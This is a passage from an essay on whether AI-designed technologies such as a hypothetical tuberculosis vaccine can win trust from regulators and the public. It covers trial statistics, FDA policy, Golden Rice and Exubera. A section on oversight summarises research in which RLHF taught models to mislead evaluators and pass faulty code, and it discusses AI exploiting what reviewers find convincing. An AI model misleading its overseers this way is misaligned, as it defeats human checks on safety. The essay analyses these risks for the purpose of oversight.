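If no harm appears among 3,000 vaccinated people in a trial, the result still cannot rule out a harm rarer than 1 in 1,000. If half the volunteers get a placebo, the trial needs 6,000 people to include 3,000 who are vaccinated.

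Harms that also have other causes are harder to detect. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a stroke in a normal year and the vaccine doubles the risk. With 3,000 people in each group, researchers would expect about three strokes with the placebo and six with the vaccine, but chance alone often produces a difference of that size.

A one-year trial can't detect a harm that takes five years to appear, however many volunteers it has. Adding volunteers would also reveal little about misuse, because trial staff follow the instructions. Outside the trial, a busy clinic may reuse needles, and somebody might adapt the manufacturing method to make something dangerous. Other effects appear only at scale. A strain of the bacterium that evades the vaccine gains a big advantage once most of a country is vaccinated, but it would gain almost none in a trial of a few thousand people scattered across a city.

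Regulators can deal with some of this after approval by starting in a few districts, recording side effects and stopping if something goes wrong. Understanding how the vaccine works also helps where trials are weak. Reviewers who know that it contains no live bacteria can rule out that it causes tuberculosis without a 30,000-person trial.

### Weak judges and strong experts

A regulator that has to rely on an expert's account may know far less than the expert. AI researchers have studied this situation because people will have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

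One approach is to have two experts argue against each other. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues asked questions about long stories that two AI debaters could read but the judges couldn't. Each debater defended a different answer, and software confirmed which of their quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Making the debaters more persuasive helped the judges, presumably because the honest side benefited more from the extra skill.

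A single expert who wants approval is more dangerous. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models with rewards based on human approval, then gave evaluators a few minutes to judge each answer. The training made answers more convincing but no more accurate. The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on questions about a text and 18 on programming tasks. Some of the faulty programs passed all the tests the evaluators wrote. Nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone. Kumar and Garrabrant had predicted a similar problem five years earlier.

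These models are old now. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Engels and colleagues, examined what happens as the gap in ability widens, measuring it with the Elo ratings used in chess. A chess player rated 400 points below an opponent would expect to score about 9%. How well overseers did at that disadvantage depended on the format. They succeeded 52% of the time in a debate game, but only 9% to 14% of the time in three other games, including one that involved finding hidden flaws in code.

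People in the 2026 persuasion experiments barely noticed when an AI told them something inaccurate, but a regulator's staff have big advantages over them and over Wen's evaluators. They have months, they can demand the raw data, and they can refuse to decide until they get it. They can also arrange a debate. A rival manufacturer has a strong incentive to look for faults in the tuberculosis vaccine, and the regulator could have a second AI do the same. The judges in Khan's experiment could rely on genuine quotations, and the regulator needs something similar, such as trial records that neither side can alter.

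The Riemann proof is the extreme case. Lean's kernel is a far simpler program than Claude and has no built-in knowledge of number theory, yet it could check Claude's proof. Claude had to present the proof in steps so small that checking them required no expertise.

### AI-designed medicines in practice

Regulators already review AI-designed medicines, and they mostly treat them like any others. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration published a draft guideline, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*. It covers AI that produces evidence on whether a drug is safe, effective or well made, but not AI that helps to discover drugs. A company therefore doesn't have to explain how its AI designed a molecule. But if it uses an AI model in place of some animal tests, it should define exactly what the model is for, assess the risk,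 plan how to establish that the model is credible, carry out the plan and document the results.

The European Medicines Agency's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) takes a similar position. The agency wants the amount of testing to depend on the risk, and lists interpretability as one consideration alongside predictive performance. Canada's Drug Agency is more demanding about AI that extracts evidence from patient records. Mondaq's *AI-Generated RWE* reports that the Canadian agency wants companies to keep an explainable non-AI method as their main approach where it gives robust results.

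The best current example is rentosertib, a drug for a disease that progressively scars the lungs. Its developer, Insilico Medicine (2026), used AI both to choose the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule. According to the trial's lead investigator, nobody had previously linked this protein to scarring. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports the results of an earlier trial with 71 patients. After 12 weeks, lung capacity had risen by an average of 98.4 millilitres among those on 60 mg a day, the highest dose mentioned, and fallen by 20.3 millilitres among those on the placebo.

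In September 2026 Insilico began a trial with 320 patients, each of whom will get the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. It should finish at the end of 2029. If half the patients get the drug and none of them suffers a particular harm, the risk of that harm could still be as high as 1 in 53, by the 3/n rule. That may be acceptable in a serious lung disease for which existing drugs can only slow the damage, but a regulator couldn't accept it in a vaccine for healthy children.

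No AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The closest is zasocitinib, which the FDA should decide on in early 2027, although people disagree about whether it counts because its discoverers also relied on physics simulations. City News Service cites a 2024 analysis in which 80–90% of AI-discovered molecules passed the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety, well above the industry average. But only about 40% passed the second phase, which tests whether the drug seems to work, about the same as ordinary drugs. The sample was small, but it gives regulators no grounds for trusting an AI's prediction that a drug will work, which is a good reason to keep the trials.

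Two changes at the FDA give predictions and explanations a larger role. In June 2026 the agency revised its draft guidance on proving that a drug works, moving the emphasis from two good trials to one trial plus confirmatory evidence, which may include information about the drug's biological mechanism (Mondaq, *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance On Demonstrating Substantial Evidence Of Effectiveness*, 2026). In September it issued a rule making clear that companies can assess safety before human trials with methods other than animal tests, including computer models, if the methods are validated and suitable for the question (FDA, 2026).

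Both changes seem reasonable and could save a lot of time and many animals. But while reviewers can count the patients who recovered in a second trial, they have to judge how convincing an account of a mechanism is. An AI that knows what reviewers find convincing could exploit this. The FDA wants confirmatory evidence to be as informative as a second trial, and the standard should probably be stricter for an AI-written account if the AI has been learning from past FDA decisions.

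For medical devices that use generative AI, the FDA (2026) has outlined a possible approach that resembles how people train and evaluate doctors. A device would first take benchmark tests, and then developers would confirm its performance in clinical use. The FDA's document is a discussion paper and sets no policy, as National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses, but it shows a regulator considering how to judge a system by its performance when nobody can fully explain it. Examiners likewise assess surgeons without understanding their brains, although an exam is less informative if the candidate behaves differently afterward.

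### What if applications multiply?

A science-only AI might produce thousands of promising medicines. AIAIAI.FYI gives typical success rates of about 70% in the first phase of trials, 33% in the second and 25–30% in the third. At those rates, about 230 of every 1,000 new drugs would reach the third phase and 58 to 69 would pass it. Each third-phase trial needs 300 to 3,000 patients, so 230 trials would need 69,000 to 690,000. If AI multiplied the number of candidates by ten without improving their chances, developers might run out of suitable patients before the regulator had too few reviewers.

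Better drugs would shift more work to the regulator. If 90% passed each trial phase, the same 1,000 candidates would lead to 729 applications, about twelve times as many.

The FDA has begun using a language model, Elsa, to help staff write and summarise reports, and plans to use AI agents in pre-approval reviews (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*). But the commissioner who pushed for this has left, as have the chief AI officer and the acting head of information technology. The acting commissioner said AI remained a top priority, though an industry executive told Bilodeau it was unclear who now leads the work.

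An AI reviewer would save time, but it might not be independent in the way that Lean's checkers are. Suppose a company revises its application thousands of times until a leading language model finds no more faults. A similar model used by the regulator would probably find none either, and that would be little evidence that the application is sound. The regulator could keep its model private, vary its questions between applications, and have people examine a random sample in depth.

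A regulator also has to make sure that someone remains responsible. Mondaq's *FDA Moves On Two Fronts* (2026) describes a manufacturer that used AI to write its drug specifications and production procedures. When FDA inspectors found gaps, company representatives reportedly said they hadn't known about the requirements because the AI hadn't flagged them. The FDA sent a warning letter. If its own reviewers had relied on a similar AI, they might have missed the gaps too.

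Certificates can take over some of reviewers' work. A computer can rerun the statistics from a trial's raw data, and a proof checker can examine control software overnight. This leaves reviewers more time for questions that need judgement, such as whether the trial measured the right thing.

### Does explaining a design take a model of the regulator?

Reviewers will still want explanations, if only to decide what to test. To write them, an assistant needs some idea of what its readers know, so it can't be entirely ignorant of people. But it can write for toxicologists in general, without predicting what a particular toxicologist will decide or knowing how she gets along with her director. A competent scientific writer can write these explanations and the rest of the application, so near-human skill should be enough.

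The designer and the explainer can also be different, as with the Riemann proof. The proof was certified within a day. At that point no human understood it, according to the mathematician Daniel Litt in ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has since posted a draft that explains the mathematics, but a mistake in the draft would not make the theorem false.

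Institutions take longer to accept a result. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on November 22. Its rules require publication, general acceptance among mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, which a more persuasive Claude couldn't shorten.

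A mistaken explanation of the vaccine could do more damage, because the regulator would use it where the trial offers no evidence, for example to judge whether protection will last ten years. The regulator can guard against this by asking for explanations that make testable predictions. If the vaccine supposedly works by triggering a certain antibody, vaccinated volunteers who didn't produce the antibody should have caught tuberculosis about as often as those who got the placebo. The regulator can check this in the trial records, and the result won't depend on how well the explanation is written.

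An assistant that the manufacturer rewards for approvals has the same incentive as the models in Wen's experiment. The regulator would do better to run its own assistant, give it the technical files and reward it for finding errors.

None of this fully solves the problem for a technology whose full effects can't be tested on a small scale. Suppose a science-only AI designs a particle to spray into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. Researchers can test it in a laboratory and release a few tonnes, but they can't compare a treated Earth with an untreated one. Regulators would have to rely heavily on explanations and computer models, so they would have the strongest reason here to want a designer that knows nothing about how to convince them.

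## Will the public accept a technology it cannot check?

A regulator can demand the raw data on the tuberculosis vaccine and study it for months, but a parent in a clinic queue relies on proxies, as most people do when judging a technology. Proxies are easily learned facts that hint at whether something is safe, such as who made it, who vouches for it, who profits, and whether people can refuse it. Relying on them is often sensible, because someone who can't evaluate a protein can still reasonably ask why the company selling it also wrote the safety report.

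Many people want to be able to refuse a technology whether or not anyone has found a danger in it. US campaigners spent years in court over labels for genetically modified food. In August 2026 a federal court ruled that a labelling exemption for highly refined ingredients, such as corn oil, must end by January 2028. Center for Food Safety's *Federal Court Sides with the Public's Right to Know* (2026) presents this as a victory for people's right to decide what they eat. A label lets shoppers avoid the oil, though it doesn't show whether the oil is safe.

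### Do opponents simply know too little?

According to the deficit model, people oppose a technology because they don't understand it, so education will win them over. Fernbach, Light and colleagues (2018), in *Consumer Understanding, Extremity, and Opposition to Genetically Modified Foods*, called this the prevailing view of opposition to GM food, but noted that education had not brought people closer to the scientific consensus. They suspected that part of the problem was that people didn't realise how little they knew.

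In one of their surveys, 501 US adults rated their opposition to GM food and their own understanding of it from 1 to 7, then answered 15 true-or-false science questions, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms. On average, the most extreme opponents scored about 8 points lower on the quiz, which was scored from −45 to 45, than people with no opposition, but rated their own understanding about 1.6 points higher. A survey on gene therapy found the same pattern. In France and Germany, opponents also rated their knowledge more highly, but their lower quiz scores could have been due to chance.

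These results partly support the deficit model. Strong opponents tend to know less science, but people who think they already understand a subject have little reason to read a leaflet about it. The surveys also can't show that ignorance causes opposition. A question about electrons doesn't test whether somebody knows who will own the seeds, or whether anyone will check for harm after the harvest. Both concerns were among the main objections to Golden Rice, the best-known GM food.

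### Golden Rice

Vitamin A deficiency blinds up to 500,000 children a year, and half of them die within 12 months of losing their sight. The body turns beta-carotene into vitamin A. Rice plants make beta-carotene, but not in the grain. *Golden Rice* recounts how Ingo Potrykus in Zurich and Peter Beyer in Freiburg engineered a rice that does in 1999 and published the result in 2000. Charities and governments paid for the research. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *Golden Rice, Part 1*, the inventors assigned their patents to the agricultural company Syngenta in 2001, in a deal that obliged it to support their humanitarian work.

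The first long delay to golden rice was largely technical. The World Economic Forum's *What's stopping genetically modified golden rice from feeding the world?* (2016) reported that breeders still couldn't match the yields of the varieties farmers already grew. A better advocate could have done little about that, since poor farmers have good reason to avoid a smaller harvest.

Food regulators in Australia and New Zealand, Canada and the United States all accepted Golden Rice as safe in 2018. Its health benefit is less certain. Genetic Literacy Project's *Golden Rice* explains that the aim in the Philippines was to supply 30–50% of the average vitamin A requirement of young children and of pregnant or breastfeeding women, with supplements and a more varied diet providing the rest. The campaign site Food Revolution Network objects that the feeding trials used well-nourished people, and that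 a journal retracted the best-known trial in children. The point about well-nourished children is fair, but the retraction was over ethics approval and consent, not because the measurements were wrong.

The second delay was in getting permits. The Philippine Rice Research Institute (PhilRice), a government body, applied in February 2017 to run field trials and to sell the rice as food. It got the two permits in May and December 2019. In July 2021, according to PhilRice, the Philippines became the first country to approve Golden Rice for commercial growing. The team then began planting in seven provinces and supplying school meals.

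The third delay began in October 2022, when the farmers' network MASIPAG, Greenpeace Southeast Asia and others petitioned the Supreme Court for a writ of kalikasan, a remedy that protects the constitutional right to a healthy environment. The Supreme Court passed the case to the Court of Appeals, which revoked the growing permit on April 17, 2024 and stopped work on a GM eggplant.

Ong (2024), who wrote the decision, gave three main grounds. First, scientists disagreed about the risks. Second, the regulator had no system of its own for detecting illness in people who ate the crops. Its staff checked fields for resistant insects and read the scientific literature, but otherwise waited for complaints. Third, the biosafety committee for a field trial in Isabela province had no elected local official when PhilRice applied, although the rules required one.

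The problem with the committee was partly clerical. One member, Beatriz Acob, was an elected village councillor in 2017, but the application listed her only as president of a federation of rural clubs, and the court refused to count her as an elected official. Her term ended in 2018. PhilRice asked to add an elected official on May 28, 2019, eight days after the regulator issued the trial permit. A competent legal assistant with a copy of the rules could have caught both mistakes. The court might still have ruled against the rice, but only on its other grounds.

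The court upheld its ban in August 2024, and PhilRice appealed to the Supreme Court. In December 2025, Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025) reported that even government projects to support the rice had stopped. The appeal was still pending in April 2026, according to ANU's *Opening pathways to transformative change* (2026).

The table gives a judgement on what might have shortened each delay.

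| Delay | A better advocate | A better product | A different owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breeding, from 2000 until at least 2016 | Little help | Yes, a rice that yields as much as ordinary rice | Perhaps, if the owner had spent more on breeding |
| Philippine permits, 2017–2021 | Perhaps, by getting opponents a proper hearing | Perhaps, with stronger evidence of a health benefit | Probably not, as a public institute was already applying |
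| Court case, since 2022 | Some help, mainly from more careful legal work | Some help, from a record of safe use elsewhere | Probably not |

A record of safe use is hard to get when nobody wants to be the first to use a technology. During the hearings, one judge asked whether it would matter if people in several other countries already ate the crops.

Golden Rice suggests that more social skill would not have been enough to get the crop adopted. According to ANU, the project included communication and social research from the beginning, and the team worked with farmers, nutritionists and provincial governments. Its leader, Russell Reinke, said they had learned that "people need to know you care before they care about what you know." This account may be flattering, since ANU is describing its own honorary professor's work. But the team did win full approval before losing in court.

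Anticipating and preventing the lawsuit may not have required a superhuman adviser, since the opponents were open about their intentions. MASIPAG and Greenpeace sent the regulator a joint letter in April 2017 demanding a hearing, and MASIPAG repeated the demand that September. The government's anti-poverty commission held two dialogues, but Greenpeace still complained in 2019 that the regulator hadn't heard its opposition. An ordinary official could have arranged a hearing and set up a way to monitor the rice's effects.

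### Who gains, and who owns it?

Distrust of genetic modification can't be the whole explanation, because GM corn has spread widely in the Philippines. It covered 741,000 hectares in 2025, up from about 11,000 more than two decades earlier, according to Manila Bulletin. At a seminar described in ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026), an economist reported that insect-resistant corn had raised farm productivity by an average of 30%, which more than paid for seeds that cost about twice as much. ISAAA promotes GM crops, but farmers' decisions to plant the corn also suggest that they benefit from it. Golden Rice mainly benefits the children who eat it, so rice farmers, like the leather cutters in Sialkot, may have little to gain from adopting a new technology.

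Public ownership doesn't seem to settle objections about corporate control either. In April 2026 the Philippines approved another GM rice, enriched with iron and zinc, about six months after PhilRice applied (PhilRice, 2026). PhilRice developed it with the International Rice Research Institute, and neither is a seed company. Yet in Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice*, an officer of the MASIPAG network warned that corporate-owned GM crops would replace traditional seeds and could trap farmers in debt. MASIPAG also argued that poor nutrition comes from poverty and low wages, so the government should deal with those. Better information about iron wouldn't answer that argument. A legal guarantee that farmers can keep and replant the seeds might address the concern about debt.

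Supporters of Golden Rice tend to blame activists for the whole delay. Reason's *Over 100,000 Kids Have Died Due to Greenpeace Blocking Genetically Enhanced Rice* (2026) cites Abi Olvera's estimate that the delay killed about 106,000 children in 11 countries. It also mentions a 2016 letter in which 100 Nobel laureates told Greenpeace to stop its campaign, so the rice has had distinguished advocates. But such estimates depend on when farmers would otherwise have started growing the rice, and on how many children who lack vitamin A would have eaten it. WashU's *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers* (2020) reports a study that found most families at risk of vitamin A deficiency can't grow the rice themselves, so they would need a shop that stocks it at a price they can afford.

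In a survey of 333 Filipino adults, described in ISAAA's *Building Public Trust and Improving Market Access Could Strengthen Golden Rice Acceptance* (2026), the best predictors of willingness to eat Golden Rice were reliable information and confidence that it would be on sale. Ease of access was a stronger predictor than what other people expected of the respondents. The survey measured only intentions, and people who already like the idea of the rice may be more optimistic about finding it in shops.

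### What gets people vaccinated?

Vaccination trials give firmer evidence, because researchers can assign messages, payments and clinics at random and then count injections.

Milkman and colleagues (2022), in *A 680,000-Person Megastudy of Nudges to Encourage Vaccination in Pharmacies*, tested 22 sets of text messages on Walmart pharmacy customers in the United States. On average the messages raised flu vaccination by only 2.0 percentage points, from a base of about 29%. The most effective set told patients that a flu shot was waiting for them. Experts had predicted the result badly, as they had with the US city letters, and neither they nor laypeople expected this set to do best.

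Payments did somewhat better in Sweden. *Monetary Incentives Increase COVID-19 Vaccinations* (Campos-Mercade et al., 2021) found that an offer of about $24 raised vaccination by 4.2 percentage points, from a base of 71.6%. Several messages in the same trial made people more likely to say they would get vaccinated, but had no clear effect on whether they did.

The largest gains came where access was worst. *Improving Immunisation Coverage in Rural India* (Banerjee et al., 2010) compared villages in Rajasthan. In the control group, only 6% of young children were fully immunised. Reliable monthly vaccination camps raised this to 18%. Camps that also gave parents lentils at each visit and a set of metal plates at the end raised it to 39%, 33 percentage points above the control group. Many of these parents evidently had no fixed objection to vaccines, since small gifts were enough to bring them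 in.

Easier access doesn't always help. Milkman and colleagues (2024) found that reminders raised COVID-19 booster uptake among US pharmacy customers by about 1 percentage point, and that adding an offer of free rides didn't raise it further. Most of them could probably get to a pharmacy already. How well each method works depends on what was stopping people, so the trials don't give a fixed ranking of methods. A ministry should find out whether parents are unwilling, forgetful or too far from a clinic before it pays for a persuader.

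### A chatbot against a leaflet

*Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials* (2025) reports a randomised trial comparing an AI chatbot with government health material on the HPV vaccine, which protects against a virus that causes cervical cancer. Some parents talked with the chatbot for three minutes, others read the government material, and a control group did neither.

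| What parents got | Immediate effect on intention (standard deviations) | Effect after 45 days |
|---|---|---|
| Government material | 0.53 | Modest |
| Default chatbot | 0.48 | None detected |
| Chatbot with a more conversational style | 0.33 | None detected |

If intentions follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.53 means the average parent who read the material was keener than about 70% of the control group. The figure for the default chatbot is 68%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The lasting effect is the more important result, because parents often have to wait for an appointment.

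This result may differ from the experiments in which AI beat champion debaters because those conversations lasted about 14 minutes, and the AI used them to supply dozens of facts. It had much less time to do that in three minutes. A good leaflet also contains many facts, which parents can read at their own speed, and this one carried the government's name. The trial can't separate these explanations, and a longer conversation might have done better.

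The researchers also asked parents whether their children had since been vaccinated, the result that matters to a ministry. They note that earlier studies of health chatbots often found that people's intentions improved soon afterwards, but several found little or no effect on behaviour. The Swedish messages had the same weakness. A ministry that judged its chatbot by how parents felt at the end of a conversation could spend a lot of money without vaccinating many more children.

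### Does it matter that an AI designed it?

Parents might distrust the tuberculosis vaccine because of what it does to the body or because an AI designed it. More trial data should ease the first worry but may not ease the second. A survey could separate the two by describing the same vaccine to four random groups. Two groups would be told that an AI designed it, and two that scientists did. In each pair, one group would be told that the safety trial was large and the other that it was small. If mentioning AI lowered acceptance equally for large and small trials, people would be reacting to the designer rather than the evidence.

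People seem more willing to accept an unfamiliar method when it treats an illness. In Fernbach and colleagues' US surveys, average opposition was 4.5 out of 7 for GM food but 3.1 for gene therapy, although both involve altering genes. An AI-designed drug for a fatal lung disease may therefore meet less resistance than an AI-designed food, and an AI-designed vaccine for healthy children might fall somewhere in between.

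Evidence is mixed on whether being labelled as AI is a disadvantage. Players labelled as AI got worse terms in Godazgar and colleagues' bargaining experiment, but the label didn't make Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot less effective. Neither experiment tested whether people would accept a pill or an injection.

Governments can regulate a product by what it does rather than how it was made. The European Parliament moved in that direction in 2026, when it approved rules that treat many gene-edited plants more like conventional crops, according to Breakthrough Journal's *Global Shifts in Plant Biotech Regulation* (2026). Medicines regulators already take a similar approach to AI-designed drugs. This may be good science, but a health ministry would still be unwise to keep quiet about AI's role in a vaccine. Parents who found out later would have reason to doubt the ministry's honesty, which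 they rely on to judge the vaccine.

### Is trust a matter of conduct or of skill?

One view is that institutions earn trust by what they do, so extra persuasive skill adds little. The Philippine court wanted proof of safety and legal compliance, and a more persuasive lawyer couldn't have made up for the lack of a monitoring system. The Indian camps worked partly because the nurse reliably turned up.

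The opposing view is that conduct builds trust only if people notice it and interpret it correctly, and that getting them to do so takes fine social judgement. Somebody has to decide whether a priest or a midwife should announce the vaccine, and whether an apology for an old mistake will calm people or renew their anger. Industry and its allies have been running seminars on GM crops for Philippine judges. These may teach the judges useful science, but opponents could easily see them as lobbying the court, and a good adviser would weigh that risk.

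The first view has better support. In these cases, competent people could identify most of the helpful steps by asking, reading the rules or running a trial. Social judgement still matters, but local midwives and officials often have more of it than a distant expert. Superhuman skill might help most with people whose objections rest on values, and they are also the most likely to resent being targeted.

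A persuader known to be superhuman has a further problem. Suppose a parent thinks there is an 80% chance that a new vaccine is safe, and then listens to an ordinary advocate. The advocate can make a convincing case 70% of the time if the vaccine is safe, but only 20% of the time if it isn't, because the weak points show. A parent who finds the case convincing should now be about 93% sure:

(0.8 × 0.7) / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 0.93

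Suppose a superhuman persuader can make a convincing case 95% of the time for a safe vaccine and 90% of the time for an unsafe one. The same calculation gives 81%, so the parent has learned almost nothing. As a persuader gets better at defending false claims, people have less reason to believe its true ones.

Many parents won't reason like this on their own, but they don't need to if a newspaper or an opposition politician tells them that the ministry is using a machine that can talk anyone into anything. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, just knowing that a chatbot was trying to persuade them halved its effect on participants.

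The ministry could respond by limiting its assistant to a published list of facts and letting outside doctors inspect the conversations. A convincing answer would then be better evidence that the vaccine is safe, because the assistant could no longer argue as well for an unsafe vaccine as for a safe one. These limits would also make superhuman persuasion skill less useful.

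## Must a science AI model people to design something they will use?

A good product needs less persuasion than a bad one. If the tuberculosis vaccine takes three painful injections, some parents will give up after the first, however well the nurse explains the schedule. A single painless dose would need much less explaining. A designer can therefore reduce the need for persuasion in advance, but a science-only AI would have to do so while knowing very little about the product's users.

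How much a gap in a science AI's knowledge of people matters depends on what it doesn't know. Suppose the AI has to design an inhaler for people who live with a tuberculosis patient and need a dose of a protective drug every day for three months.

| Knowledge of | What the designer might ask about the inhaler | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Bodies | How hard can a six-year-old breathe in? How firmly can an arthritic thumb press? | Physiology and measurements |
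| Behaviour | How many doses do people miss? Do they leave the inhaler in a hot kitchen? | Counts of what people do |
| Minds | Will a teenager use it in front of classmates? If the drug has no taste, will people think the inhaler is empty? | Asking people, or a human model |

The AI needs to know about bodies to design an inhaler that works. This is hardly a safety concern, because knowing how a child's lungs fill with air doesn't help anyone deceive the child's parents. The AI may need only a number to account for behaviour. If people miss one dose in five, it can look for a drug that protects for two days, without knowing why they miss doses. The questions about minds come closest to what worried Kumar and Garrabrant. If the AI got all of those wrong, the inhaler would still deliver its drug, but people might leave it unused for the three months.

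These kinds of knowledge are connected. If teenagers miss more doses on school days, an AI that knows what a school is could start to guess that embarrassment is the reason.

### Can any task be free of people?

Kumar and Garrabrant conceded in *Thoughts on Human Models* that even abstract tasks reveal something about the people who set them. A thousand puzzles that each take a person about ten minutes show roughly how much people can keep in mind at once. Practical tasks reveal more. It's hard, for example, to describe the task of designing a mass transit system without describing its riders.

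In a conversation that Bensinger transcribed, Shah argued that a useful AI must model people to some degree, because it always needs some information about human preferences to do something people like. He described human modelling as a scale from 0 to 10, and thought that a system's place on it depends mainly on its task rather than on how people train it.

Information theory measures this kind of information in bits. The answer to a yes-or-no question provides one bit if it rules out half of the remaining possibilities. Suppose the AI has found 1,024 inhaler designs that deliver the drug equally well. Learning that people want an inhaler that fits in a pocket might leave 512 designs, and learning that they want to work it with one hand might leave 256. After ten such answers, one design remains, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Twenty answers would pick one design out of about a million. If a question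 doesn't split the designs evenly, the AI usually learns less from the answer.

Twenty bits is very little information, but a real product involves thousands of choices, such as the angle of the mouthpiece or the sound of the lid. The AI would need little information about people if physics determined most of these choices, but a lot if users cared about most of them.

However, the number of bits is a poor measure of danger. Ten bits about which official is in debt might help a system manipulate someone, unlike ten bits about pockets and thumbs. During the audience questions, Donald Hobson objected that mutual information (how much one thing reveals about another) was too low a bar for deciding whether a system models humans. Garrabrant replied that he hadn't meant it as the test, and that the right concept might not exist yet.

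Some scientific tasks need almost no information about human preferences. Shah's example was AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. How a protein folds doesn't depend on what people want. He was more doubtful that developers could teach an AI good scientific reasoning in general without having it learn from humans, mainly because learning from humans is so much easier.

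### Training on data from an alien world

Developers could try to keep all information about people from an AI. One proposal is to train it only on data that would be just as likely in a universe where very different creatures had built the AI, such as silicon-based octopuses whose atoms follow different laws. Developers would also run the AI as a fixed calculation with no clock, network connection or source of randomness, so that it could learn about the outside world only from its data.

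An AI that learns Go by playing against itself passes the test, because the rules contain no clue to who wrote them. Training it on a simulation of randomly shaped objects colliding would be more useful to an engineer, but would also teach it more about the real world.

The AI has no way to tell which universe it is in, because the same calculation on the same data gives the same answer in both. Some small clues about people remain. For example, the way a computer rounds numbers reflects conventions that human engineers chose, but an AI would struggle to learn any psychology from that.

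The main objection to training a science AI on data from an alien world is that useful technology has to fit the human economy. An AI that designs a faster computer chip needs to know how existing factories make chips, which tools are available, and what software the chip has to run. All of this would be different in the octopuses' world. An AI trained on their data might therefore be able to solve a narrow optimisation problem within chip design, but not to design a chip that somebody could manufacture.

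In its strictest form, the proposal also rules out designing a tuberculosis vaccine, because octopuses made of different atoms wouldn't get tuberculosis. But developers could choose to include facts about real chemistry and real human bodies, and require only that the data be just as likely in a world where people had different minds and societies. Measurements of immune cells would meet this requirement, but a price list wouldn't, so the AI couldn't know that glass vials are cheap and a certain enzyme is very expensive. People would have to supply the costs as plain numbers, which would again give the AI a little information about their world.

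### Turning wishes into specifications

Human engineers already translate what people want into specifications that don't mention people. If users of the tuberculosis inhaler don't want their neighbours to notice it, an engineer can require it to be under eight centimetres long and set a maximum noise level. The AI can then design an inhaler that meets those limits without modelling its users.

An AI that knew enough about people could still infer from the size and noise limits that users want to hide something, though it would be hard to do much with that information. The greater risk is that the engineer forgets a requirement. As Kumar and Garrabrant noted, explicit specifications tend to leave out things people care about, which is one reason researchers want machines to work out more of the task themselves.

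A specification can miss much of what determines whether people will use a product, as happened with the inhaled insulin Exubera. Pfizer launched it in 2006 as an alternative to injections for people with diabetes. By then, trials had included more than 2,500 patients, and inhaled insulin controlled blood sugar about as well as conventional insulin treatment. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Small rival takes deep breath* (2007), Pfizer had hoped for as much as $2 billion a year in revenue but took in $12 million over nine months. It gave up on the drug in October 2007 and reported a $2.8 billion charge, according to Pharmaceutical Technology.

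Some of the faults had nothing to do with psychology. An AI that knew only about blood sugar could have spotted the problem with dosing, for example. *Rainbow's end*, an editorial about the withdrawal, explains that the powder came in blisters of 1 and 3 milligrams, equivalent to about 3 and 8 units of injected insulin. Patients had to combine them to make up a dose. No combination gives 4, 5, 7 or 10 units, although a single unit can make a big difference to some patients. A dose of exactly 36 units takes seven blisters, three large and four small.

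Biology also partly explains the price. *The expanding role of aerosols in systemic drug delivery* puts the cost of inhaled insulin at about $5 a day, compared with $2–3 for injections, and reports that the body absorbed only 10–15% as much of it as of injected insulin. Patients had to inhale roughly seven to ten times as much for the same effect. They also needed lung function tests, which cost several hundred dollars each, according to FDAnews' *New Diabetes Therapy’s Failure Offers Valuable Lessons*.

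The inhaler was also bulky, and according to *Beyond the Needle*, users had to assemble it first and it took longer than an injection. They still needed needles to inject a longer-acting insulin. A Pfizer executive, Ian Read, admitted that the company had underestimated the burden on medical practices, which had to test patients' lungs and train them to use the device (Outsourcing-Pharma's *Pfizer counts the cost of Exubera, Nektar suffers* (2007)). A nurse who has to teach people to use a product is in effect one of its users, and people writing specifications can easily overlook her.

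An engineer could have written nearly all of this down: the device should adjust doses by one unit, fit in a pocket, be quicker to use than an injection pen, require no extra tests, and cost no more than injections. None of these requirements would teach an AI how to manipulate anyone. Other companies developing inhaled insulin learned some of these lessons and chose smaller devices with more flexible doses.

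But Pfizer's most basic mistake was to assume that people with diabetes would do almost anything to avoid a needle. In *Studying the Hurdles of Insulin Prescription (SHIP©)*, Martinez, Consoli and colleagues (2007) surveyed 1,487 French patients taking diabetes tablets. About 70% were reluctant to start injecting insulin, while 83% said they would be motivated to start if they could inhale it. One of the researchers worked for Pfizer.

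These patients weren't injecting insulin yet, and they were asked about inhaled insulin in general rather than a bulky device that cost more. According to *Rainbow's end*, injections are the main worry of newly diagnosed patients, but this fades quickly over the following months. The editorial also criticises surveys that asked volunteers in inhaled insulin trials what they preferred, since people who volunteer for these trials probably dislike needles more than most.

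Pfizer did have a model of its users, but it was wrong. An AI that learned what people want from the same surveys would probably have made the same mistake with more confidence. Experienced doctors could have corrected the mistake, as many of them had predicted that patients would keep using needles. Asking them takes ordinary skill and some willingness to hear bad news about a product expected to earn billions.

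Afrezza, a later inhaled insulin, had a much better inhaler that fits in a pocket, but it also sold poorly. US regulators approved it in 2014, and Sanofi, which had agreed to sell it, pulled out in early 2016 because of the low sales. Injection pens had become quick and discreet by then, so even a better inhaler offered most people little.

### Testing prototypes without passing on opinions

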